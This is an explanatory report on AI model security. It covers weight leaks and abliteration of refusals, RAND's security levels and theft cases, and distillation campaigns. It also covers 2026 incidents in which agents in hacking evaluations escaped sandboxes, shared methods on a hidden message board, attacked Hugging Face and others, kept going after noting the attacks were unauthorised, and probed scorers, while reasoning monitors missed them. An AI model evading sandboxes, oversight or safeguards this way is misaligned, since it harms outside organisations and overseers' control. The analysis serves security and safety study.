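Leaked code loses value as the company replaces it with new versions, but a leaked model keeps working exactly as it did when it leaked. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute, once a model's weights are public, the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor its use, screen requests, ban users, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model.

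The main remaining protection is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. A common way to remove it, called abliteration, is to compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, find the pattern associated with refusing, and edit the weights to suppress it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* found that Hugging Face listed more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated". Sometimes users can get past refusals without editing the weights. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers succeeded in getting past the refusals by retrying a few times.

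Takedown notices work on websites, but not on private disks or on torrents, which have no central host. Even a recall that removed 99.9% of 40,000 copies would leave 40, and anyone who had one could share it with everybody again.

Computing costs limit who can run a very large model, but less than one might expect. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long simulated attack on a company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A group that obtained leaked weights would pay to run the model but not to train it, since the developer would already have paid for that.

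### Would the model have become public anyway?

Irreversibility matters less if everyone will soon have an equally capable model. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, compared the best open-weight and closed models for the research organisation Epoch AI, using an index that combines many tests. From January to May 2026 the open models trailed by four months on average, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI had found in October 2025. One can build an objection to worrying about leaks on that figure:

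1. The best openly released models trail the best closed ones by about four months.
2. The lag is about the same for the abilities that could cause a catastrophe.
3. Somebody will in fact publish a model as capable as the leaked one.
4. Having the model a few months early makes little difference to the harm people do with it.

If all four are true, a leak does little more than bring forward a release that was coming anyway.

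Epoch AI's average is well supported, but it measures the time between releases, and a company may leak a model it has not released. Anthropic was still testing Mythos with early-access customers when the draft announcement of the model leaked. If such a model's weights leaked three months before release, and an open equivalent came out four months after release, people with the leaked copy would be seven months ahead.

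The lag also varies by ability. On 70 short hacking tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. By October 2026 the lag in hacking ability was six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. It was about seven months on a test in which models reason about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

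These figures support the objection more than they first appear to. A lag of seven months is still short, and AISI had measured six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI also thinks its methods slightly underestimate what open models can do. But it tested only hacking and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities, so the results don't show how long the lag is for, say, help with biological weapons.

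An open equivalent may not always appear. In April 2026 the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured, and AISI says it cannot predict from its results whether open models will match them. GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight hacker at its release, but CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. A developer may also withhold a model because it is dangerous. If every other developer able to build an equivalent also withheld it, a leak would permanently give the public capabilities it would otherwise never have had.

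That much restraint seems unlikely, because a single developer can end it. The Decoder reports that when the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, it helped to develop attacks without resistance. Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

The objection's weakest claim is that a few months make little difference. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have anything comparable. If defenders need six months to prepare and an open equivalent appears after five, attackers have one month against unprepared targets. If the weights leak on the day defenders get access, attackers have six. More generally, when defenders need D months and the open equivalent arrives after L months, such a leak extends the period of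 danger by D or L months, whichever is shorter. The harm depends on the model. Five extra months might hardly matter for a model that writes convincing spam, but could be disastrous for one that can shut down hospitals.

Supporters of open weights reply that defenders need these models too. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a July 2026 letter that open models "broaden defensive capability". For example, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face turned to open-weight models because the guardrails on closed models blocked some of its investigation. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic, Papadatos, who answers that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, which a hospital cannot do.

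The argument that access to model weights helps defenders is stronger for planned releases than for leaks. A hospital's security team can adopt a published model that comes with documentation and a licence, but will hesitate to run an unlicensed file from a message board. If the leak goes unnoticed, defenders may not know they need to hurry.

Better measurements could settle much of this dispute. Evaluators could measure the lag separately for hacking and biology, with safeguards removed, and include models that companies use only internally. Software makers could publish how quickly customers fix the flaws that closed models find. The most direct evidence would be a comparison of serious attacks before and after open models gain an ability that only closed models had. If attacks hardly increased, early access would look much less important, whereas a sharp rise would mean that each month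 of delay was worth protecting. The comparison would be rough, because attackers can also misuse closed models and investigators can seldom tell which model someone ran on a private machine.

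## Theft by insiders, criminals and states

Theft is the deliberate taking of model weights or secrets by an insider, a criminal group or a state. Safe default settings and checklists prevent many leaks, but they are much less effective against a thief, who may already work at the company and will look for whatever it has left unprotected.

The standard work on the problem is *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which the American research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are valuable. They combine the results of the data, methods and computing that went into training, which for OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. Weights are also easier to guard than ideas, because a file of a terabyte or more takes time to move and few people need to read all of it.

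### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

RAND lists 38 attack routes in nine categories. Four are familiar from ordinary computer security: running unauthorised code, using someone else's login details, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing that system, for instance by finding a less protected copy of the weights. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI. The other four are eavesdropping and similar ways into closed networks, physical entry to buildings and machines, attacks through suppliers, and the use of people through bribery, extortion or getting an accomplice hired. Attackers have used the vast majority of the 38 routes against real organisations.

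Closing one route does little to reduce the total risk of theft if the others stay open. Suppose that in a given year a thief has an independent 5% chance of succeeding through each of the nine categories. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 37%. If the company spends its whole security budget on halving the risk in one category, the total falls only to about 35%. RAND therefore advises companies to complete one level of security in every category before paying for the next level.

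The experts also rated how feasible each route was for attackers of different strength against an average technology company. They largely agreed about what amateurs and criminals can do and about attacks over a network, but disagreed much more about what states can do and about spying, break-ins and attacks through suppliers. Eight routes looked infeasible for everyone except states, so a security team used to dealing with criminals may never have considered them. Nearly all of the experts were worried about insiders.

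### The five security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and defines a security level to match each class. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the fictional scenario AI 2027, lists the budgets and team sizes for each class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their resources | Typical measures added |
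|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 and several days | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Up to $10,000 and several weeks | Weights only on servers, tracking of copies, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million, several months, about 10 professionals | Restricted software for using the weights, approval by more than one person, an insider-threat programme |
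| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Up to $10 million, a year, about 100 people | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights in use, a ban on unauthorised devices |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion, several years, about 1,000 people | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, strict limits on suppliers |

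SL2 is mostly good ordinary security practice, applied without gaps. It does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. At SL3 the company assumes that someone hostile already has access. Researchers can still run and study a model, but only through software that makes the model file hard to copy. At SL4 the company builds the most critical protections into hardware instead of relying on software. One such protection is confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data encrypted except inside a sealed part of the processor. The experts overwhelmingly favoured it as the next step, although it was not ready for routine use in mid-2024.

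RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. As with safeguards before a launch, the extra layers add much less protection if one rushed team or one faulty product can disable several of them.

The upper levels are the least certain part of the framework. Some experts thought that SL3 would keep out every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some said that a company could not protect its weights without cutting access to a few dozen people at most, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND offers its lists of measures as a guide for security teams and does not claim that completing them makes a company safe.

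### How far developers have got

There is little public evidence about the security level that developers have reached, partly because companies have good reason not to describe their weak points. In April 2025 Dean estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 2 and that Google might be at level 3. He assumed that about 1,000 employees at a leading company could interact with the weights in their daily work, which would make insiders very hard to stop. He drew on anonymous polls of security professionals but had not inspected the companies, and his estimate is now well over a year old.

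RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) applies the same five-level approach to the methods and know-how that make models better. The full report states that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels. This leaves open whether any developer could stop a determined insider. The RAND statement is consistent with Dean's estimate, and neither gives reason to think a developer could withstand a leading intelligence agency.

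In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible with existing technology. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from frontier developers, is now trying to make it possible. In March 2026 it published the first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The group wants to ensure that by 2028 or 2029 developers can reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. Its main concern is a company close to automating its own AI research, because anyone who stole such a company's model would also get the model's ability to build better ones.

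SL5 would require much more than security equipment. Under the draft, developers would train and use their most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. The weights would be kept in a separate enclave within that network, where staff would have to test and approve all code before it runs. Buildings would have to meet rules based on those for American intelligence facilities, and even people with the highest internal clearance would have to work in pairs. Each enclave would occupy a single site, and large transfers between sites would travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several distant data centres.

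Some of the protections needed for SL5 do not exist yet. The security features of commercial AI chips are not designed to withstand physical attacks, and chip makers need years to add new ones. Nobody has a reliable way to detect training data that a skilled attacker has poisoned. A private company may be unable to vet its staff as thoroughly as a government can. RAND expects SL5 to require help from national security agencies, and the professionals Dean polled mostly agreed.

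A developer would bear most of these costs, whereas much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on outsiders. The security measures would also slow its research while its rivals carried on as before. Dean judged in 2025 that leading companies still gained more from giving staff broad access to the weights than from restricting it. The buildings and chips needed for SL5 take years to produce, so a company that waits until its model is dangerous will be too late to protect that model at that level.

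### A limit on outgoing data

One of the measures at SL4 limits how much data can leave the enclave. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, so that the file is 1 terabyte (TB), or 8 trillion bits. A thief who can send 100 million bits a second needs 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours, to transfer it. If every connection out of the enclave passes through a device that lets out no more than 10 gigabytes (GB) a day in total, the same transfer takes 100 days.

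The delay gives defenders time to notice the theft. If their monitoring has a 5% chance of detecting the transfer each day, a one-day theft would go unnoticed 95% of the time, and a 100-day theft only about 0.6% of the time. The developer might also have replaced the model before the 100 days were over. These figures assume that the chance of detection each day is independent of the other days. An intruder who had disabled the monitoring could continue for all 100 days undetected.

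The device has to enforce the limit physically, because an intruder who controlled the company's computers could switch off a software limit. Thiergart and colleagues want the limit to hold even if every other protection fails.

Limiting how fast data can leave the enclave does not stop an employee from walking out with a disk, so the higher security levels also include supervision and inspections. Nor does it protect a second copy that a cloud provider or business partner keeps elsewhere. Smaller models would take less time to transfer, with one of 30 billion parameters taking three days. Defenders should not count on the full 100 days even for the large model, because someone inside the enclave could cut the transfer to 50 days by first storing each parameter in half a byte, with some loss of quality.

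Secrets are far smaller than weights. A 10-kilobyte note explaining a new training method would pass through the device in less than a tenth of a second. Dean compares 1 kilobyte of secrets with 2 TB of weights and says the weights are about a million times larger, but by his figures they are two billion times larger.

Limits on outgoing data are harder to apply to a public service, because it has to send answers to its customers. If 100 million people each receive 1,000 words a day, at about six bytes a word, the service sends out 600 GB a day. A thief who controlled a connection with that allowance could take the 1 TB file in less than two days. This may help explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to combine with normal work, while others called them ineffective and very disruptive. A limit of 10 GB a day suits a research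 system that mostly needs to send out short results. For models that serve the public, RAND recommends developing specialised hardware that can pass on answers without exposing the weights.

### Three cases

The best-known theft cases at American AI developers involve information about AI technology and company plans. No one has shown that a thief took a model's weights in any of these cases.

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, spent about a year from May 2022 copying confidential files to a personal cloud account. A 2025 indictment put the number at more than 1,000, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The stolen files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors accused Ding of meanwhile dealing with one Chinese technology company and founding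 another, and of hiding both from Google. They also said he had an intern use his badge so that he would appear to be at the office while he was in China.

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, a crime that requires knowledge or intent that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The judge threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He found too little evidence that Ding, when he took the files, knew or intended that the theft would help the Chinese government. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than 12 months for the trade secret thefts, above the standard range of zero to six months.

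Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, but the State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network. Hess (2026) reports sanctions on five Chinese entities in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

Ding's lawyers argued at trial that many Google employees and contractors could read much of the material, and that nobody had proved it was used commercially. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports that the jury rejected this defence. If the lawyers were right about the access, the case also reflects badly on Google's security, because an employee with permission to open a file has already passed most of the barriers that would stop an outsider.

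The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and taken details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023, but did not tell the public or the FBI because they reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer data and was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

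In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen and an engineer on OpenAI's product team. According to Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device* (2026), the criminal complaint states that OpenAI staff found an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room around 30 September. Investigators think it was installed two days earlier. They cite security footage of Alfozan near the room, where he was not authorised to attend meetings. They also cite questions to a chatbot about building and hiding a recorder, which were sent from an account associated with his wife.

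Prosecutors charged Alfozan with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries a maximum of five years in prison. No court has convicted him. His lawyer, William Pernik, says in The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026) that the government has not accused his client of stealing trade secrets or of working for a foreign state. He also says the alleged conduct seems wholly out of character.

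OpenAI said its own investigation had identified Alfozan, and it dismissed him on the day of his arrest. The company reported no sign that anyone had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to Mesazhi's *SHBA, arrestohet një shtetas saudit nën dyshimin se vendosi pajisje regjistrimi*, an Albanian report based on the Anadolu news agency. Although a microphone cannot copy weights, it could have recorded an executive explaining why the next model works better than the last.

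Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some valuable insights fit into a brief conversation, a few lines of code or a glimpse of somebody's screen. They find 44 ways a thief might obtain them. Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, in which each employee learns only what their job requires. At the higher levels, it would restrict travel, remote work and ordinary discussion between researchers. It could also stop a worried employee from learning enough to recognise a danger.

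### Distillation

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without taking any files. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to an existing model, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that since at least late 2024 these companies have extracted billions of tokens, or pieces of words, from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The agencies consider it likely that the Chinese government knew.

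The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. They also allegedly sent requests through intermediaries known as "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from and got round regional bans. The agencies say the companies copied skills such as step-by-step reasoning, programming, customer service and the use of software tools. Moonshot, for instance, allegedly used answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

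Some details in the advisory are odd. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Its list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released as an open-weight model. These details are a reason not to treat every entry as established, though they do not refute the main allegation.

It is debatable whether any of this is theft. The alleged copiers bought access to a service, and the American companies still have everything they had before. The agencies describe distillation as a legitimate research technique and accuse the six companies of violating terms of use. TechRadar's *FBI, NSA warn Chinese AI companies like DeepSeek and Alibaba* also says the technique is not illegal in itself, although the article describes the campaigns as stealing. Critics add that American developers trained their own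 models on books and websites without asking the authors. However, a buyer who uses false identities after a ban is not an ordinary customer. If the allegations are true, "copying by deception" is a more accurate description than "theft".

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model at once, while a company that distils it needs its own model, chips and engineers, and gets an imperfect imitation. But the company does not have to copy the original model's refusals, and Kimi K3 did not refuse to help in the government hacking tests. If Moonshot did train K3 on answers from Claude, a closed model, some of Claude's abilities may now be in an open-weight model without Claude's safeguards. Nobody has shown how much of K3's hacking skill came from Claude.

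The limit on outgoing data would barely slow distillation, since a billion tokens of text take up roughly 5 GB, or half of one day's allowance in the earlier example. Developers have to look for suspicious customers instead. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs such as accounts that never pause and new subscriptions that reach their maximum use immediately. The agencies suggest giving such customers subtly altered answers or switching them to a weaker model without telling them. That could also hurt honest customers, because a company that runs automated requests all night may look much like a distiller and would not know why its results had become worse.

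### From a stolen file to a catastrophe

In the argument that theft could lead to a catastrophe, someone steals the weights of a dangerous model, runs it, removes its safeguards and uses it to cause great harm. A state might instead use the model to catch up with its rivals, who respond by taking more risks. A critic can dispute every step of this argument.

No developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a leading model's weights. The two known cases of such weights getting out, LLaMA and the Mistral model, were leaks. This may mean that theft is harder or less attractive than security experts assume.

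The more likely a successful theft is to become public, the stronger the lack of news is as evidence against one. If someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a state has already stolen a leading model, and that such a theft would become known only one time in ten, hearing nothing should lower the estimate only to about 28%. If the suspected thief is instead a criminal group whose theft would become known half the time, the estimate should fall from 30% to about 18%. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. Victims often fail to notice such intrusions for years, and they may also keep quiet, as OpenAI did about the 2023 hack. The lack of news is therefore decent evidence that criminals are not openly selling stolen frontier models, but weak evidence about whether states have stolen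 any.

Running a stolen model requires computing power and knowledge of how its parts fit together. RAND considers both obtainable, since the structure of the file may reveal the design. It put the cost of running the models of 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens, so $10,000 would pay for at least two billion tokens. The 1 TB model in the earlier example would need 13 chips with 80 GB of memory each just to hold its weights, which rules out most amateurs but not a criminal syndicate. A thief who gets an encrypted file without the key cannot run the model, so RAND's basic measures include encryption and the safe storage of keys.

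Removing the safeguards is the easiest step, as the thousands of altered open-weight models show. But a thief cannot unlock an ability that the model lacks. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested how dangerous somebody with the weights could make it by training it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The trained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. The experiment supports OpenAI's decision to publish that model, although OpenAI was testing its own product. It gives little reassurance about theft, because a thief would probably target a much stronger model that its developer had decided not to publish.

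Causing great harm is the most doubtful step. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) argues that in the long run, preventing such harm depends less on controlling models than on controlling the other things needed to cause it. Someone who wants to release a pathogen needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill as well as a model's advice. A hacker needs much less, because the model can do a large part of the work itself.

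The attackers most able to steal a frontier model are not the most likely to use it for mass killing. A major state has skilled hackers, but it also already has weapons scientists and has to fear retaliation. Terrorists may want mass casualties, but few of them could defeat even SL3. Criminal syndicates fall in between, and one that wanted only ransom money could still shut down hospitals. The danger grows if the thief sells the model or loses control of it, because it can then reach people who could never have stolen it. Sytsma notes that higher acquisition costs matter most to those for whom the decision is close. Good security may therefore deter many criminals but fail against a state.

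The evidence that theft would intensify the AI race consists mainly of reasoning and scenarios. In Dean's forecast, China steals the leading American model in early 2027, and the American government responds by helping the developer tighten its security. A theft could also have less effect, because the thief might lack the chips to make full use of the model, or the model might be out of date within months, particularly if openly published models are close behind. A model that can automate AI research would be worth much more to a thief.

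Theft could also weaken the case for caution at the leading company. A developer six months ahead of its rivals can spend three of those months on further safety tests and still be first. If its executives believe a rival has a copy of the model, they are more likely to fear that three months of testing would lose them the lead.

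## AI agents that reached outside systems during developers' own tests

A model can also harm outsiders while its weights stay on the developer's own servers. In 2026 several developers discovered that models they were testing for hacking ability had broken into the systems of organisations with no part in the tests, although nobody had told the models to attack real companies. The models were working as agents, able to run programs and send requests over a network by themselves.

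Tests of this kind are inherently hazardous. To find out the most a model can do, the developer switches off the filters that stop customers from using it for hacking, then gives it something to break into. Safety depends on the sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to keep the model away from real systems. If the sandbox fails and nobody is watching, the company is in effect running a hacking tool on the open internet.

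### Six weeks of warnings at OpenAI

The best-documented case involved a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI ran the test in its own sandboxes, which had no open internet connection. But agents could install software from a package store on OpenAI's network, and that store could reach the internet.

According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents in training runs began in May to leave notes for one another in this store. By 26 May some of them had used it to get onto the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden access. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that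 the run did not have to stop.

The agents carried on until the store crashed late on 4 July. Responders then found that the agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the store offline, rebuilt it with tighter access and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and within about a day agents had found another way onto the internet.

At that point the leaders of the incident response had not realised that there was a message board, although on-call staff had identified it on 27 June. This looks like the structural secrecy that Vaughan described. The responders fixed a software flaw, but the larger danger was that agents meant to work alone were sharing what they learned.

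### The victim noticed first

Over the following days the agents used previously unknown flaws in the store to reach the internet, then got into Hugging Face's systems using login details they found online and weaknesses in its software. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is sold to the public. Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of source code.

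The design of the test contributed to this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post that accompanied the technical report, states that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Some of these may have had no solution. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from those 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to be discussed. The agents rarely gave up, and OpenAI now says it has to train models to stop safely when a task is broken.

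OpenAI describes the attack mainly as cheating, with agents looking for answers online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were more interested in how the scoring worked, because they had already found a way to produce the answers and wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they got them. If they are right, hiding the answers better would do little to deter an agent trying to understand the scorer.

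Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents were getting further into its research systems, where they read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys, on 19 July. A security alert that day led OpenAI to start shutting the test down.

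On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI learned from this reply that it was the attacker, and told Hugging Face the same day and the public on 21 July.

OpenAI's agents had therefore been attacking Hugging Face for days before OpenAI knew. OpenAI began investigating after an alert about the agents' activity on its own network. According to the technical report, that activity played no part in the attack. Without it, OpenAI might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server.

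By 23 July, OpenAI staff had reported that every job using that family of models had been shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still running. The company apparently had no complete list of where its most dangerous research models were in use.

### What outside investigators could examine

OpenAI let in two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. They spent six days at the company and took no payment, but accepted about $400,000 of free computing. They received about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not question the main model, which OpenAI had locked away.

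The two sides agreed on seven questions, nearly all about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they cooperated or hid their actions. At OpenAI's request, the investigators added a question on whether the test had encouraged the behaviour. The scope excluded the adequacy of the safeguards, the quality of OpenAI's investigation, OpenAI's plans for repair, the events in May, and the agents' later move into OpenAI's systems.

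Outsiders have checked much of what is known about the agents, but very little about how OpenAI managed them. The late-May sighting, the 27 June alert and the July restart are known from OpenAI's own account. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's findings, but it was working for OpenAI and its lawyers.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited the investigators to thirty direct excerpts from the models' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and they say this affected some of their drafting choices, though they stand by their conclusions. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, and could not rule out that the model, which had taken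 part in the attack, misled them.

The day before it agreed these terms, METR had called for broader inquiries after such incidents, including attempts to trace the behaviour back to the models' training. The Decoder reports that METR acknowledged a full investigation could take weeks or months. The narrow inquiry was still useful, because without it the public would have had only OpenAI's word for how many agents took part.

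### One contractor, several developers

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. It stopped all such tests the same day, and by the next day it had found three break-ins. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model had entered the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April, so the company had missed them for three months.

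Irregular, an outside contractor, built the test environments. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left internet access on. Neither company was watching the tests live, and neither had read the records closely enough to notice.

In one test, the made-up target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

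In August, while collecting records it had promised to show METR, Anthropic found a batch that its first search had missed. The batch included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to find a way to abandon its task. In a September follow-up, Anthropic reported that a much wider search, of about 481 million records, found no other case as serious.

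All four incidents happened in environments from the same contractor. Meta and Google had similar cases, and both shared a contractor, Irregular, with Anthropic. Sharing a contractor makes failures coincide. If four developers build their own environments and each has a 10% chance a year of leaving a connection open, all four will almost never be exposed in the same year. If they all rely on one contractor with the same chance of error, and the error reaches every client, all four will be exposed together about one year in ten. The average number of exposed developers is the same in both cases, but with a shared contractor one mistake affects the whole industry at once. The industry can also fix a shared fault quickly, provided that the first client to find it makes sure the others hear of it.

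### Telling the people affected

Anthropic identified its first three incidents on a Friday and contacted the organisations the following Monday. It could reach only two of them before it published. Neither had noticed the intrusion, so they could not start changing passwords or checking for damage until Anthropic told them. The three months before Anthropic discovered the incidents therefore delayed their response far more than the weekend did.

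OpenAI handled a case in Australia much more slowly. In June, its agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew of this in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, a delay of between ten days and almost six weeks, depending on when in August it found out. A company may need time to confirm what its agents did, since a hasty warning can be wrong, but this need not take weeks. OpenAI had warned Hugging Face on the day it saw evidence of a connection, and Anthropic took three days to warn three victims.

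A delay in telling the system's owner is a separate failure from the original access. Even if no agent takes or changes anything, the owner needs to check that for itself, and the records it would use may no longer exist months later. The developer has commercial and legal reasons to wait, so whoever decides when to tell the owner should not also be responsible for defending the company's reputation.

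### What went wrong

Configuration error explains much of what happened in the Anthropic incidents. Somebody left a connection open, and Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But nobody noticed the fault from January to July, and leaving the isolation untested for that long was also a failure of supervision. Configuration error is a poor explanation for what happened at OpenAI, because OpenAI had tested its sandbox and the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about.

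OpenAI puts more weight on the models' unexpected abilities. It calls the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation. Epoch AI argues that the incident could have been foreseen, and OpenAI's dates support that view, at least for July. When the tests resumed on 7 July, agents had already reached the internet, taken control of an internal service and shared their methods with one another. The kind of behaviour that followed should therefore not have surprised anyone, though its scale may well have.

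The models may have been misaligned in a way that no manager could have prevented. There is good evidence that they were misaligned, since some OpenAI agents noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised and went ahead anyway. A few refused to take part. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, took a milder view and told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

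Anthropic changed its assessment of its incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had kept stating that it was in a simulation. It then reran Mythos 5 from various points in the record with added signs that the internet was real. The model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In September Anthropic concluded that Claude had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. In July the company had also cited as a hopeful sign that the research model stopped of its own accord, but that model went on attacking in most of the reruns.

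The models' misalignment does not excuse the managers. OpenAI found that the instructions and software around ChatGPT can make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same test. The company also has automatic monitors that read a model's written reasoning. They covered most of its internal coding work but not the ExploitGym tests. OpenAI says the current version of the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

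That estimate is probably too favourable. OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying what the agents had done. Anthropic tried some of its new monitors on its own incidents, and those that rely on a model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's insistence that everything was simulated. An alert also achieves nothing if the person who receives it lets the run continue, as happened on 27 June.

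Management may have contributed to the misalignment. The main research model was in training during the weeks when agents could use the first message board and reach the internet. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure became more common in a training run that contributed to the model, and that the training then reinforced them. If the team that saw the forbidden access in late May had been able to halt the training, the model might have been less inclined to seek such access again. OpenAI offers the reinforcement only as a possible cause and cannot prove the link.

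### Was it negligence?

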